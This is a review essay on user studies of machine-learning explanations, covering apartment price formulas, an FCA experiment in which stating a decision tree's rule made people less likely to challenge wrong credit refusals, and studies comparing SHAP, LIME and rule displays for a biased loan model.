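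The formula may instead have persuaded them. In the instructions for the clear two-feature model, participants read that each bathroom "is worth $350,000". This only describes the model, but a reader could easily take it as a fact about the property market and think that three bathrooms justify a high price. The red message would help in that case too, because it suggests that the usual rule may not apply. The experiments cannot separate the two explanations because the researchers did not record what people looked at or ask them to think aloud. Such records would be particularly useful because volunteers in some studies barely look at explanations.

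Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that an experiment can show that people decide badly only if it gives participants enough information, including how their answers will be scored, for a perfectly rational person to work out the best answer. By their count, only 10 of 39 studies that reported shortcomings in AI-assisted decisions met this standard.

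This objection would be hard to answer for the apartment experiments. Participants' fee did not depend on their accuracy, none of the practice apartments combined one bedroom with more than one bathroom, and apartment 12 had no sale price. Participants had to know from ordinary life that a third bathroom adds little to a tiny apartment, and nobody can say exactly how far below $1.5 million their estimates should have been. The objection is weaker against the comparison between displays, because the researchers randomly assigned participants to displays and gave everyone the same facts about the apartments.

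### From a formula to a tree

None of these experiments used a decision tree. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues say the results might differ for trees, credit decisions and expert users, among other cases.

In one respect their clear model is closer to a contribution plot than to a tree. In a linear formula, an extra bathroom moves the price by the same amount whatever the other features are. If the features are independent, each one's SHAP value is therefore its weight multiplied by its distance from the average. The ten ordinary test apartments averaged 1.3 bathrooms and 1,002 square feet, for which the two-feature formula gives about $1,197,000. With these as the comparison group, a SHAP plot for apartment 12 would start at that price, add $595,000 for the bathrooms, subtract $276,000 for the size, and end at $1,516,000. The clear group had largely the same information. The result may therefore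 carry over to contribution plots at least as easily as to trees, although the experiments included neither.

A tree would get the same apartments wrong in a different way. Suppose a very crude tree split apartments only by whether they had two or more bathrooms, and predicted the average price for those that did. Five of the 20 ordinary apartments in the experiments had two bathrooms, and they sold for about $2.2 million on average. The tree would predict that price for Apartment 11, more than three times what it sold for, because it would group Apartment 11 with the large family apartments that usually have a second bathroom. In the same way, the invented lender's tree gives everyone with a collection account a risk of 40%.

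If overload explains the apartment results, a small tree should do less harm than a formula, because the reader follows one short path and has nothing to multiply. If persuasion explains them, a tree could be just as bad, because "Two bathrooms, therefore $2.2 million" is easy to follow and sounds like a reason. The credit experiment by Belton and colleagues, which took its cases from a decision tree, had a similar result, so the problem is probably not limited to linear formulas.

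### What a reader can verify

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps someone make a better decision only if it lets them verify the model's answer. For example, if a program reports that 8,633 is not a prime number and gives 89 × 97 as its explanation, the reader can confirm the answer with one multiplication, without knowing how the program found the factors. The apartment formula doesn't let participants verify the price in this way. They can confirm that three bathrooms and 726 square feet produce $1,516,000, but this only shows that the model did its sums correctly.

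Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, reach a similar conclusion more formally. They distinguish the correct answer for a case, f(x), from the model's answer, g(x), which is wrong when the two differ. Explanations usually come from g alone, so they can teach people what the model does, but they cannot show where g differs from f unless the reader brings some knowledge of the task, which Chen and colleagues call intuition. In the apartment experiments, people's guesses showed that the clear two-feature formula had taught them about g, but they needed to know something about bathrooms to see that $1.5 million was wrong.

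Such knowledge can also mislead people. In their own experiments, Chen and colleagues found that people agreed with the model more often when they had no chance to use their intuition, and also when the explanation matched it. Most people believe that extra bathrooms raise the price of a home, so a formula that adds to the price for each one looks sensible even when it adds too much. A loan officer who distrusts anyone with an unpaid debt might accept the 40% branch for the same reason.

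People may also skip a check they could make because it takes too much effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found that people over-rely on AI less when checking takes little effort. This seems to favour trees for finding data errors, because an officer can quickly trace the path and compare it with the file, provided the file is correct. Logic errors take more effort to find, because she has to judge whether the rule suits this applicant, and the tree doesn't show that.

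On this reasoning, a tree should reduce over-reliance when the facts are wrong but help much less when the rule is wrong. It may even do harm if an officer who has traced the path feels that she has checked the decision, when she has only checked how the model reached it. She may be less likely to make this mistake with a contribution plot, which has no path to trace, although none of these studies tested that.

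The argument probably underrates trees in one way, because an officer who notices what a short path leaves out has a reason to look further. But the apartment experiments raise some doubt about how often people would notice. The two-feature displays also showed plainly that the model ignored the number of bedrooms, yet people who saw the clear version still accepted most of the inflated price.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest three changes that might help: warning users about unusual cases, asking for their own estimate before they see the model's, and hiding the model's workings until users ask to see them. The warning has the best support because the fourth experiment tested it directly, but the researchers already knew which apartments the model would get wrong. A lender would need to find such cases automatically, and officers would soon learn to ignore a system that flagged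 too many ordinary files.

People can inspect a readable model for mistakes before using it, but the participants had no chance to do this. The researchers designed the trap apartments after seeing from their own formula that it would overvalue extra bathrooms. Someone at the lender could study a tree in the same way, notice that one branch leads to refusal for every applicant with a collection account, and arrange a warning for those with high incomes and low credit use. The officer would then see the warning on the files where she learns least from tracing the path.

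## The Financial Conduct Authority experiment on credit refusals

Belton and colleagues asked British adults to judge five credit card applications that a decision-tree algorithm had assessed. The apartment experiments had involved neither loans nor decision trees. The researchers varied how much each person learned about how the algorithm reached its decisions. People who read the tree's decision rule caught the fewest wrong decisions but were the most likely to say they had enough information.

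The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, published the experiment as a research note in February 2025. Four of the six authors worked for the FCA at the time and the other two for the University of Warwick. The FCA attributes any errors in such notes to the authors, whose views may differ from its own. The note sets no expectations about how lenders should explain their decisions.

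### Five applicants

The tree predicted whether someone would miss a scheduled payment within the next 12 months, and the researchers invented five applicants for it to assess. The lender's messages about them, reproduced in *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025), contain these facts:

| Applicant | Collection accounts, last 24 months | Late payments, last 24 months | Credit already paid off | Credit limit in use | Income | Total card limit |
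|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly accepted | 0 | 0 | 100% | 11% | £40,000 | £2,300 |
| Correctly refused | 4 | 1 | 20% | 96% | £21,117 | £400 |
| Refused because of a false record | 1 (really 0) | 0 | 100% | 11% | £40,000 | £2,300 |
| Refused on £180,000 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 11% | £180,000 | £6,000 |
| Refused on £280,000 | 0 | 1 | 2% | 80% | £280,000 | £2,000 |
| Average past applicant | 0.10 | 0.14 | 47% | 38% | £43,166 | £10,257 |

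The applicant with the false record was otherwise identical to the one the lender accepted. Participants could find this data error by comparing the lender's message with the applicant's profile, and it was the only mistake they could confirm this way.

The other two wrong refusals were logic errors. The applicant on £180,000 did have a collection account, and the path ended there. The applicant on £280,000 had no collection account, so the path continued through late payments, the share of credit paid off and the share of the limit in use, then ended in a refusal without any check on income.

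That last applicant only just met the conditions for refusal. The path ends in refusal for people who have paid off 2% or less and are using more than 78% of their limit. This applicant had paid off exactly 2% and was using 80%. With a limit of £2,000, owing £40 less would have taken the applicant off this path.

### Four ways to explain the decision

The researchers recruited 8,860 adults through Prolific, an online panel, and assigned each of them at random to one of four explanations. Everyone saw the applicant's full profile, the decision and a message from the lender. According to the message, an algorithm helped the lender's credit card officers find risky applications but could not lead to a rejection by itself. The rest of the message differed between the groups:

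- The plain list showed all six facts about the applicant, the average for past applicants and the source of each fact. It came with a warning that the algorithm did not always consider everything in the list.
- The feature table showed only the facts that the tree had used for this applicant. It labelled each one as "most important", "very important" or "important" and gave the direction of its effect on the chance of approval.
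- The combined table showed the same facts as the feature table, with the averages and sources added.
- The combined table with the rule also had a sentence stating the tree's decision rule for this applicant.

For the applicant on £180,000, the rule was to reject anyone with more than 0.5 collection accounts in the last 24 months, which means anyone with at least one. Participants saw the same rule for the applicant with four accounts and for the one with the false record, so they had to look at the rest of each applicant's profile to tell the correct refusal from the two wrong ones.

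Participants imagined that they were the applicant and took the profile to be true. They knew the algorithm could make mistakes. For each application, they accepted the decision, challenged it or said they did not know, and then chose a reason from a short list. The applications came in random order, and participants earned money for each correct answer. They then answered three comprehension questions, again earning money for correct answers, and four questions about their attitudes.

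### The results

The table gives the percentage of correct judgements with the plain list, and the difference in percentage points for each other explanation. The last two rows give the percentage of people who agreed that they had enough information and the percentage who felt confident about disagreeing with a decision. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the plain list.

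| | Plain list | Feature table | Combined table | Combined table with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five applications | 82% | −3* | −4* | −7* |
| Correct acceptance | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Correct refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| False collection account | 92% | +2* | +2* | 0 |
| Refusal on £180,000 | 77% | −6* | −6* | −18* |
| Refusal on £280,000 | 51% | −11* | −15* | −20* |
| Had enough information | 62% | +12* | +13* | +16* |
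| Confident about disagreeing | 72% | +6* | +4* | +4* |

Nearly everyone judged the sound decisions correctly, and over 90% of every group challenged the refusal based on the false record. The logic errors were much harder to catch. Only half of the people shown the plain list challenged the refusal of the applicant on £280,000, and fewer than a third of those shown the rule did.

The overall scores depend on the researchers' mix of cases, which had two logic errors for every data error. A lender whose mistakes came mainly from bad records might find the feature table more useful than the plain list. If the two logic errors tested are typical, people would catch more wrong refusals with the feature table than with the list once about four in five were data errors. No mix of these errors would favour the combined table with the rule over the one without it.

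### What the decision rule added

The two combined tables differed only in the rule, so comparing them isolates its effect. Belton and colleagues had planned this comparison before they ran the experiment. For each wrong refusal, a smaller share of people challenged the decision when they could see the rule:

| Wrong refusal | Combined table | With the rule added |
|---|---|---|
| False collection account | 95% | 93% |
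| Applicant on £180,000 | 71% | 59% |
| Applicant on £280,000 | 36% | 31% |

All three differences were statistically significant, and the rule had no significant effect on judgements of the two correct decisions. Each group had about 2,200 people, so the margin of error on the 12-point fall is about 3 points either way.

When the rule was added, the share of people who failed to challenge the refusal rose from 29% to 41%, a large effect for one sentence that added so little information. The combined table for the applicant on £180,000 already had only one row, which showed that the collection account was the most important fact and had counted against approval. A careful reader could infer that the tree had used nothing else. The rule added the threshold and the words "then Reject the application". Not everyone who failed to challenge the refusal endorsed it, because this figure also includes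 people who were unsure and a few who dropped out.

For the applicant on £280,000, the rule was the only part of any explanation that showed how close the applicant was to the thresholds, which would be useful to somebody preparing an appeal. People given this information still challenged the refusal less often.

The result for the false record is also surprising, because tracing a path ought to help people find wrong facts. The rule included the fact that was wrong, yet slightly fewer people caught the mistake. The feature table and the combined table helped a little compared with the plain list, so it may be useful to have only a few facts to check. A path through a tree narrows down the facts, but a table can do the same without stating a rule.

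### Whether people found the actual mistake

Participants could challenge a wrong decision without knowing what was wrong with it. The reasons they chose help to show whether they had identified the error. Those reasons also matter in practice, because the lender told applicants in its message that it would reconsider a decision only if they gave a valid reason.

Among people who challenged the refusal based on the false record, 69% of those with the plain list said that the lender had entered their information incorrectly, compared with 78% to 80% of those with the other three explanations. Multiplying these figures by the share who challenged the refusal gives about 64% of everyone with the plain list who both challenged it and gave the right reason, compared with 73% to 76% in the other groups. The shorter tables therefore helped people find data errors more than the 2-point difference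 in challenges suggests. Many people with the plain list may have challenged the refusal because they thought it harsh to refuse someone with such a good record over one collection account, and would have done so even if the account had been real.

For the applicant on £280,000, the same calculation favours the plain list. About 31% of people with the plain list challenged the refusal and said the algorithm had ignored an important piece of information, compared with 14% to 17% of people with the other explanations.

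These figures are less reliable because the options for the two logic errors overlapped. One was that the algorithm ignored an important piece of information, and the other was that it relied too much on one piece and did not consider others. Both were true for the applicant on £180,000, but the researchers counted only the second as correct. Of the people who challenged that refusal, 12% to 19% chose the second option, while 79% on average chose the first. The researchers attributed this to the similarity of the options, which seems right.

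The options may also have taught people what to look for. Once participants had challenged one decision, they had seen descriptions of all three kinds of mistake, and they had known from the start that the algorithm could be wrong. A refused applicant who reads a letter at home has neither advantage and would probably miss more mistakes.

### Better comprehension and more satisfied readers

The tables that made people worse at catching logic errors also helped them identify which fact mattered most. In one comprehension question, participants looked again at the correctly refused applicant with four collection accounts and chose the change most likely to lead to an acceptance. With the plain list, 67% correctly chose having fewer collection accounts, compared with 83% to 85% with the other explanations. Belton and colleagues had expected this difference because the plain list did not rank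 the facts. But people could therefore know that the collection account had decided the case and still not object when it outweighed an income of £180,000.

Participants also answered a question about how the lender made its decisions. The correct answer was that the algorithm compares the applicant with similar people and flags risky cases for manual review. Only 46% of those shown the plain list chose it, as did 45% of those shown the combined table and 34% of those shown the combined table with the rule. The words "then Reject the application" may have made the decision seem automatic, although the same message said that it was not. If so, some people may have thought challenging it was pointless.

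The marking of this question is doubtful, though, because a decision tree does not look up similar people when it makes a decision. A participant who understood the rule could reasonably have chosen the option that the algorithm looks at the applicant's profile and flags risky cases, and would have been marked wrong. The third comprehension question is even harder to use, because the research note says it was about collection accounts, while *Annex. Credit where credit is due* shows a question about income. Between 86% and 89% of each group answered it correctly.

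More than 90% of each group thought that information about how the decision was made was important and helpful. The groups differed more on whether they had enough of it. After the plain list, 62% agreed that they did. Agreement was highest, at about 78%, after the combined table with the rule, which also led to the worst judgements.

The researchers also contrast the higher confidence of the three groups without the plain list with their worse judgements. This contrast is weaker than it looks, because people were asked how confident they would feel about disagreeing with a decision *if they thought it was wrong*, not how good they thought they were at finding mistakes. Someone who has found a mistake may well feel better prepared to argue about it with a table of reasons, but the problem was that fewer people objected in the first place.

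### Why a rule might discourage objections

Belton and colleagues had not anticipated these effects. After seeing the results, they proposed two hypotheses, but the experiment was not designed to test either.

The hypothesis that mistakes are harder to notice when there is more to read fits the results for the data error but not for the logic errors. For the applicant with the false record, the plain list had 18 entries (six facts, each with a value, an average and a source), while the feature table had three entries for a single fact. The counts were the same for the applicant on £180,000, but people with the plain list challenged that refusal more often than people with the feature table.

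The other hypothesis is that information about the algorithm's logic leads people to check whether the lender followed the logic rather than whether it is sound. For example, a reader who sees the rule about collection accounts and sees that the applicant has one may check only that the outcome matches the rule, without asking whether one unpaid debt should outweigh an income of £180,000. The researchers suggest that participants may have left the choice of rule to the algorithm and thought their own role was only to judge whether it had been enforced.

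The hypothesis could also explain why the rule did not help readers spot the false record. The lender's table lists one collection account and the rule rejects anyone with one, so a reader who compares the two finds that they agree. To find the mistake, she has to go back to the profile. However, the difference was only 2 points, so it is weak evidence for the hypothesis.

This is the more convincing of the two hypotheses, and it resembles the idea that people accepted the apartment formula because it sounded like a reason. But it may not explain the whole gap between the plain list and the other explanations, because the messages also differed in which facts they showed. The plain list showed the income of £180,000 beside an average of £43,166 and included a warning that the algorithm might not have considered everything. The other three messages left out the income and the warning, although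 participants could still find the income in the profile.

No group saw a table that listed all six facts and labelled the unused ones "not considered". Such a table would have helped to separate these explanations. Both combined tables left out the same facts, so the omission cannot explain the effect of the rule. The comparison between those two tables is therefore the strongest evidence in the experiment that stating the logic can itself make people less critical.

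To test the hypothesis properly, researchers could ask one group whether the rule is a good one before showing them any applicants. If people concentrate on whether the lender followed the rule, this group should challenge more of the wrong refusals than people who weren't asked.

### How far the results apply to trees and plots

The researchers put every explanation in a table, rather than a tree diagram or contribution plot, so that skill at reading charts would not affect the results, and they added the rule as text. A whole tree would have shown the other branches, including whether income mattered for any applicant, and might have made the missing question about income easier to notice. The wording of the rule may also have done some harm. "Greater than 0.5" is an odd way to describe a number of accounts, and the rule for the applicant on £280,000 put one if-statement inside another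 and joined three further conditions with "and".

The feature table resembles a contribution plot because it gives the importance and direction of each fact. The researchers mention SHAP as the usual graphical form of such an explanation. But the table covered only the facts on the path, whereas SHAP can also attribute part of the result to facts off the path, as it did for the invented applicant's low credit use. If the tree uses income in other branches, a SHAP plot for the applicant on £180,000 could have a bar for income. That bar might remind the reader of a good reason to challenge the refusal, or it might convince her that the model had already taken the income into account. The experiment doesn't show which is more likely.

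The participants were also members of the public judging decisions about themselves, not credit officers judging decisions about other people. An officer has seen other loans go well or badly and can ask for documents. She would probably start with the £280,000 income, since it was the only one of the six facts that came from the applicant rather than a credit reporting agency. Experience might help her spot a bad rule sooner, but applying the same rule every day might also make her stop questioning it.

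### What counted as a wrong decision

None of these five applicants received a loan, so there were no repayments to show which decisions were correct. Belton and colleagues labelled a decision incorrect if it differed from their own prediction of whether the applicant would miss a payment. They acknowledge that the algorithm was simplified and that real lenders also use other criteria.

The label is easy to accept for the false record, because the decision relied on untrue information. It is most debatable for the applicant on £280,000, who had missed a payment, had paid off almost none of the credit and was close to the limit. A cautious person could consider someone with that income and those habits a bad risk. About half of the people who saw the plain list did not challenge the refusal, and some of them may have had good reasons. Hullman and colleagues' objection to the apartment experiments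 also applies here, because participants lacked the information they needed to work out the right answer.

The rule made people less willing to challenge the two refusals of high earners. This counts as a loss of accuracy only if we accept the researchers' labels for those refusals.

Another difficulty is that all three wrong decisions were refusals, so the experiment does not show whether any explanation helps people stop a bad loan. The only correct refusal was an extreme case, with four collection accounts, 96% of the credit limit in use and an income less than half the average. A participant who challenged every refusal except this one would have scored five out of five. The experiment included no borderline refusals that were correct, so we can't tell whether the plain list improved people's judgement or only made them more willing to side with the applicant.

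The experiment also had no group without an explanation. The researchers argued that asking people to judge decisions without knowing how they were made would not be very informative. But participants had the profile, which contained all six facts, and a group with only the profile and the decision would have given a useful baseline. In its summary, the FCA says that the plain list "helped" people challenge logic errors and "impaired" their ability to find data errors. The experiment supports this only in comparison with the other three explanations. People with no explanation might have done as well as those with the plain list, or better.

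The experiment was large enough that the main differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Only 1.6% of participants dropped out, at similar rates in each group, and the effects did not vary by age or sex. The experiment's weaknesses are the small number of cases and the way they were built, which recruiting more people would not fix.

### Reactions and later work

Published reactions have mostly been summaries, and there appears to be no replication or journal version so far. Lewis Silkin's *FCA publishes research note on role of AI in credit decisions* (2025), from a British law firm, reports that consumers welcomed the extra information and felt more confident about disagreeing. AFIA's *FCA releases Research Note on the role of AI in credit decisions*, from an Australian finance trade body, concludes that too much information can make mistakes harder to challenge. That is misleading for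 the applicant on £180,000, where people with the longest table challenged the refusal most often, and the kind of information seems to have mattered more than the amount.

The FCA's rules require firms, where appropriate, to test whether their communications help customers make informed decisions, though the rules do not deal directly with explaining algorithms. Belton and colleagues conclude that lenders should test explanations by measuring what people do with them as well as what people say.

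The question has since become more pressing for the regulator. The FCA's board requested *The Mills Review*, a report on AI in retail finance. In it, Mills (2026) expects consumers to delegate more decisions to AI and says they will need to be able to understand and challenge the results. To inform the review, the FCA published a consumer survey, carried out in April 2026, that covered attitudes and reported behaviour. In the credit experiment, such answers would have favoured the combined table with the rule.

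## Rules against plots for a biased loan model

The FCA experiment used tables and sentences for its explanations, not plots. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) showed people rules and plots much like those that widely used software produces. Their loan model was biased against women, and each participant saw its decisions explained with one kind of display. Participants who understood the model better tended to trust it less.

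### A model that favours men

The researchers trained the model on census records, which include people's incomes but nothing about loans or repayments. The model predicted income from five features: age, education, occupation, weekly working hours and sex. It recommended a loan if the applicant's actual income was higher than the prediction. In a test set, it approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women, and 27% of people over 37 and 5.4% of younger people.

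The model combined far too many decision trees for anyone to read, so every display in the experiment, including the rules, was a post-hoc explanation.

The 818 participants came from an online panel, and most knew little or nothing about machine learning. They took part in eleven surveys of about 75 people each. Six surveys, with 438 people, compared the displays, and the other five were follow-up experiments. After a tutorial about a model that decides whether to wear a coat, everyone saw the same seven cases. Three were men, three were women, and the seventh was a man and a woman who differed only in sex. The model recommended a loan for only one of them, so an attentive participant could suspect bias regardless of the display.

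### The six displays

The invented applicant with a collection account and low credit use, whose risk is 40%, can show how the displays differ.

- Anchors gives an if-then rule: a few conditions that nearly always lead the model to the same output, whatever the other features are. For our applicant, the condition would be that she has a collection account. The display adds the rule's precision, which is how often it holds, and examples of people who meet or fail the conditions.
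- The SHAP waterfall plot stacks one arrow per feature. Hers would start at the average of 19%, fall by 3 points for low credit use and rise by 24 for the account.
- The SHAP force plot squeezes the same numbers into a single bar. Features that raise the prediction push from the left, features that lower it push from the right, and they meet at the predicted value.
- The LIME display draws each feature's contribution as a bar to the left or right of a centre line. Beside this are a chart of the probability of each outcome and a coloured table of the applicant's features.
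- ELI5, a software package, lists the contributions in a table, with green rows for positive ones and red rows for negative ones.
- Ceteris-paribus profiles are sensitivity plots, one for each feature. Hers would be flat for credit use but not for the account.

To isolate the effect of design, the researchers gave every display the same contributions in the same order, with SHAP's order as the default. The LIME group therefore tested LIME's layout more than its way of calculating contributions.

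### Comprehension, perceived bias and trust

After each case, participants answered three kinds of comprehension question: whether the model would approve the loan, which feature had the most predictive power, and which features pushed the model towards yes or no. They also rated how much they trusted the model to decide on a loan for themselves and for others, how much they trusted its data and accuracy, and whether computer models can be trusted with human decisions at all. A third set of questions asked whether the model was fair and used the right features. The scores below are averages of each person's total, so they are useful only for comparing the displays.

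| Display | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Stated trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall plot | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force plot | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 table | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Sensitivity plots | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors rules | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

The display had a significant effect on all three scores. Comprehension was far higher for the four displays that show contributions than for the sensitivity plots and the rules. People trusted the model most when shown the sensitivity plots, which they understood poorly, and second most when shown the rules, which they understood worst.

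These results are weak evidence that people trust rules more than contribution plots. Trust differed by only 3.7 points between the rules and LIME, but by 6.2 points between the two SHAP plots, which contain the same numbers. Kaufman and colleagues suspect that the force plot's unusual single bar caused the larger gap. With about 73 people per display and a p-value of 0.03 for the overall effect on trust, any one of these gaps could be partly due to chance.

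LIME's small lead over SHAP in comprehension is also uncertain. Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023), in *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, gave 46 people with technical backgrounds either LIME or SHAP explanations of a model that sorted apartments by price. The two groups predicted the model's decisions about equally well. SHAP was harder to understand for apartments near the boundary between two price classes. That is a drawback for lending, because loan officers most need help with borderline applicants. LIME did better than SHAP once the researchers added examples of the model's mistakes and of changes that would alter its decision.

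Kaufman and colleagues also asked which parts of a display had helped people understand the model. Colour was the most common answer, with 186 mentions. Only 16 people said the base value, the average from which a SHAP plot starts, was helpful, and 52 said it was unhelpful. Every bar in a SHAP plot depends on that average, so many readers probably had only a rough idea of what the bars measured.

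### How perceived bias explains the lower trust

Across the six displays, the correlation between comprehension and stated trust was −0.28. Squaring it gives about 0.08, so differences in comprehension account for roughly 8% of the variation in trust.

The researchers then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the relationship between comprehension and trust runs through perceived bias. Each extra point of comprehension was associated with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each extra point of perceived bias with 2.35 fewer points of trust. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of −0.63. The direct effect of comprehension on trust was 0.05, not significantly different from zero. On average, someone who scored 10 points higher on comprehension would score about 6 points lower on trust, but among people who perceived equal bias, better comprehension made no clear difference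 to trust.

This fits the results for the two SHAP plots well. Comprehension was nearly the same for both, but perceived bias was 2.4 points higher with the force plot. If trust falls by 2.35 points for each point of perceived bias, it should be 5.6 points lower with the force plot, which is close to the actual difference of 6.2.

The perceived bias score is rather broad, though. It went up when people disagreed that the model used all the features it should. Someone who thought the model should also consider an applicant's debts would therefore count as seeing more bias, even if she had not noticed the role of sex. The score also included ratings of the model's fairness, while the trust score included ratings of its accuracy. People who dislike a model may rate it poorly on both, which would make the link between perceived bias and trust look stronger than it is.

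Participants trusted the model 1.26 standard deviations more when they thought it would give them a loan, or would be right to refuse them one. This difference was far larger than any effect of a display on trust in the follow-up experiments. Part of it may arise because people who already trust a model expect it to treat them well.

Lower trust was a reasonable response to the census model, which used sex as a feature. A contribution plot makes that fault easy to see because it puts a coloured bar beside the word "sex". In the FCA experiment, people objected less to bad decisions when they saw the tree's rule, perhaps because they had to notice for themselves that income was missing from it. The experiments also measured different things. Belton and colleagues counted challenges to decisions, whereas nobody in the census study had to overrule the model.

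### Three experiments on cause

A correlation cannot show that understanding the model made people distrust it, because sceptical people may read more carefully. Kaufman and colleagues therefore ran three follow-up experiments, each comparing two groups who saw the same seven cases.

In the first, they added explicit values to the sensitivity plots. When the participant moved the mouse over a feature, the plot showed the model's output and the direction and size of the feature's effect.

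In the second, both groups saw a new display that combined the most helpful parts of the others, including LIME's probability chart. One group saw the biased model, and the other saw a model that the researchers had constrained to approve men and women, and older and younger people, at nearly equal rates. The constraint lowered the model's accuracy from 81.4% to 79.0%.

The third experiment changed the combined display but not the model's behaviour. One version had an extra sensitivity plot for each feature, which the researchers expected to make bias less noticeable. They simplified the other version by removing the axes.

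The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

| Change | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Stated trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit values added to sensitivity plots | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Fair model instead of biased model | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Extra sensitivity plots instead of a simpler display | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

All the effects are in the direction the researchers predicted. The third experiment is the most worrying for anyone who relies on stated trust, because people trusted the model more although it was just as biased. The result is also odd, because people perceived less bias when they could open a sensitivity plot for sex, which is about as direct as evidence of discrimination can be. They may have found the extra charts distracting or never opened the right one. The two versions differed in more than one way, so the experiment cannot separate the effect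 of the plots from that of the missing axes.

Kaufman and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for every effect on perceived bias and trust. Values that low are hard to reconcile with groups of about 75 people. With one score per person, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between groups of that size would give a p-value of roughly 0.2. By the same rough calculation, only three effects in the table would be significant: the rise in comprehension in the first experiment and the changes in perceived bias and trust in the second. The researchers may have counted each person's answers to the seven cases separately. Because one person's answers tend to be alike, this would overstate the certainty unless the analysis corrected for it. The second experiment therefore provides good evidence that people trust a fairer model more, but the evidence that changing the display alters trust is weaker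 than the reported p-values imply.

### What the comprehension questions reward

The low score for rules reflects the choice of questions as much as the rules themselves. About two thirds of LIME's comprehension score, 27.8 points out of 41.2, came from the question about which features pushed the model in which direction. A contribution plot shows this directly, while a rule lists only a few conditions that were enough to determine the decision.

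Suppose three officers each get one display for the invented applicant, and we ask them which features raised or lowered her risk. The officer with the SHAP plot says the account raised it and low credit use lowered it. The officer with the rule can name only the account. The officer with the sensitivity plots also names the account, and says credit use made no difference. All three have read their displays correctly, but if we score their answers against the SHAP values, the second and third officers are wrong about credit use.

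Other questions would favour other displays. The rule and the sensitivity plot, unlike the SHAP plot, show that the applicant's risk would stay the same if her credit use rose. Participants in Xuan and colleagues' study did better with a sensitivity map than with a bar chart of importance. Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that sensitivity plots are not meant to show importance and that different questions might have suited these plots better.

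The score of 23.0 also can't be taken as a result for decision trees. An Anchors rule looks like one path through a tree, but it has no other branches to inspect, and it holds almost always, but not always. A reader could search every branch of a whole tree for a question about sex, whereas a single rule reveals the model's use of sex only if sex is one of the conditions for that applicant.

### Whether a fair model would reverse the link

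If people lose trust because they notice bias, a clear display of a fair model should not lower their trust and might even reassure them. The second follow-up experiment does not test this, because both groups saw the same clear display and only the model changed. A proper test would need four groups, one for each combination of display (clear or unclear) and model (fair or biased).

*A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (Schoeffer, Machowski and Kuehl, 2021) reports a small pilot study in which 58 people saw home loan refusals by a model. Gender was the least important of the model's eleven features. One group saw only the applicant's features, a second also saw the features ranked by importance, and a third saw the ranking and three changes that would have led to approval. Average trust on a five-point scale was 2.92 in the first group, 3.39 in the second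 and 3.83 in the third, but only the difference between the first and third groups was significant. Trust and understanding were positively correlated (0.41).

This is the opposite of the result for the biased model, but the studies also measured understanding differently. Schoeffer and colleagues asked people how well they understood the explanation rather than testing them. In the study by Kaufman and colleagues, people's ratings of their own understanding correlated at only 0.33 with their scores. Someone who likes an explanation may well call it both understandable and trustworthy.

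Seeing sex in the list of features can also be enough to cause distrust. Most participants in the pilot study named gender as the most inappropriate feature, even though it hardly affected the model. Some people who saw the fair census model still called it discriminatory because it included sex and age. All 19 non-binary participants across the surveys judged the model they saw discriminatory. In a real lender's model, bias might instead enter through a feature that looks harmless, such as occupation, and a clear display might then increase trust in the biased model.

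### Tree diagrams against SHAP plots

In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) compared a whole decision tree with SHAP plots. They recruited 168 people who worked in schools and 168 who worked in property rental and leasing. The school staff saw models that predicted which students would fail, and the property staff saw models that predicted which houses would sell for at least $645,000.

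Each participant worked with one readable model and one black box, in random order. The readable model was either a decision tree, shown as a diagram, or a linear regression, shown as a formula. The black box was a random forest, which combines many trees, presented with or without SHAP plots. Everyone also received a general description of the model, including the overall importance of its features. Participants then predicted the model's output for one student or house. For another, they named the feature that mattered most to the model overall.

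On average, people did no better with the readable models than with the black boxes, and they found the readable models more confusing. School staff were best at predicting the output when they had the black box without SHAP plots, while property staff were best when they had it with the plots. Both groups were worst at naming the most important feature when they had the tree. Many chose the feature at the top or one at the end of a branch, although the description of the model identified the important features.

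This counts against the assumption that a tree needs no explanation, but both tasks had weaknesses. The school staff did best with the display that gave the least information, so many of them may have relied on what they knew about students and hardly needed an explanation. The other task favoured SHAP, because the longest bar in the plot nearly always belonged to the feature most important overall. Bell and colleagues also admit that the wording confused some people, who thought the question was about the individual student or house. A question about how the model reached its decision in that one case would have suited the tree much better.

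The study also compared the models' accuracy. Schools and tax assessors can follow up only some cases, so the researchers checked what percentage of the top quarter of each model's predictions were right. For the students, the tree scored 58% and the random forest 70%. For the houses, both models scored 78%, and another black box, which participants did not see, scored 85%. Wanner, Herm and colleagues (2021) likewise found that users perceive a much less gradual trade-off between performance and explainability than people usually assume, and that the trade-off depends on the situation.

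A smaller study held the model constant. In *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree*, Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues (2023) built small trees that predicted heart disease and described them in words to 49 members of the public. For one tree, participants read both a patient's path through it and a list of the features that, according to SHAP, raised the risk. They rated how completely each explanation accounted for the prediction, then marked the features they thought the model had used.

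| Explanation of the same tree | Completeness rating (0 to 1) | Error in marking features (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Path in words | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| SHAP list | 0.64 | 0.12 |

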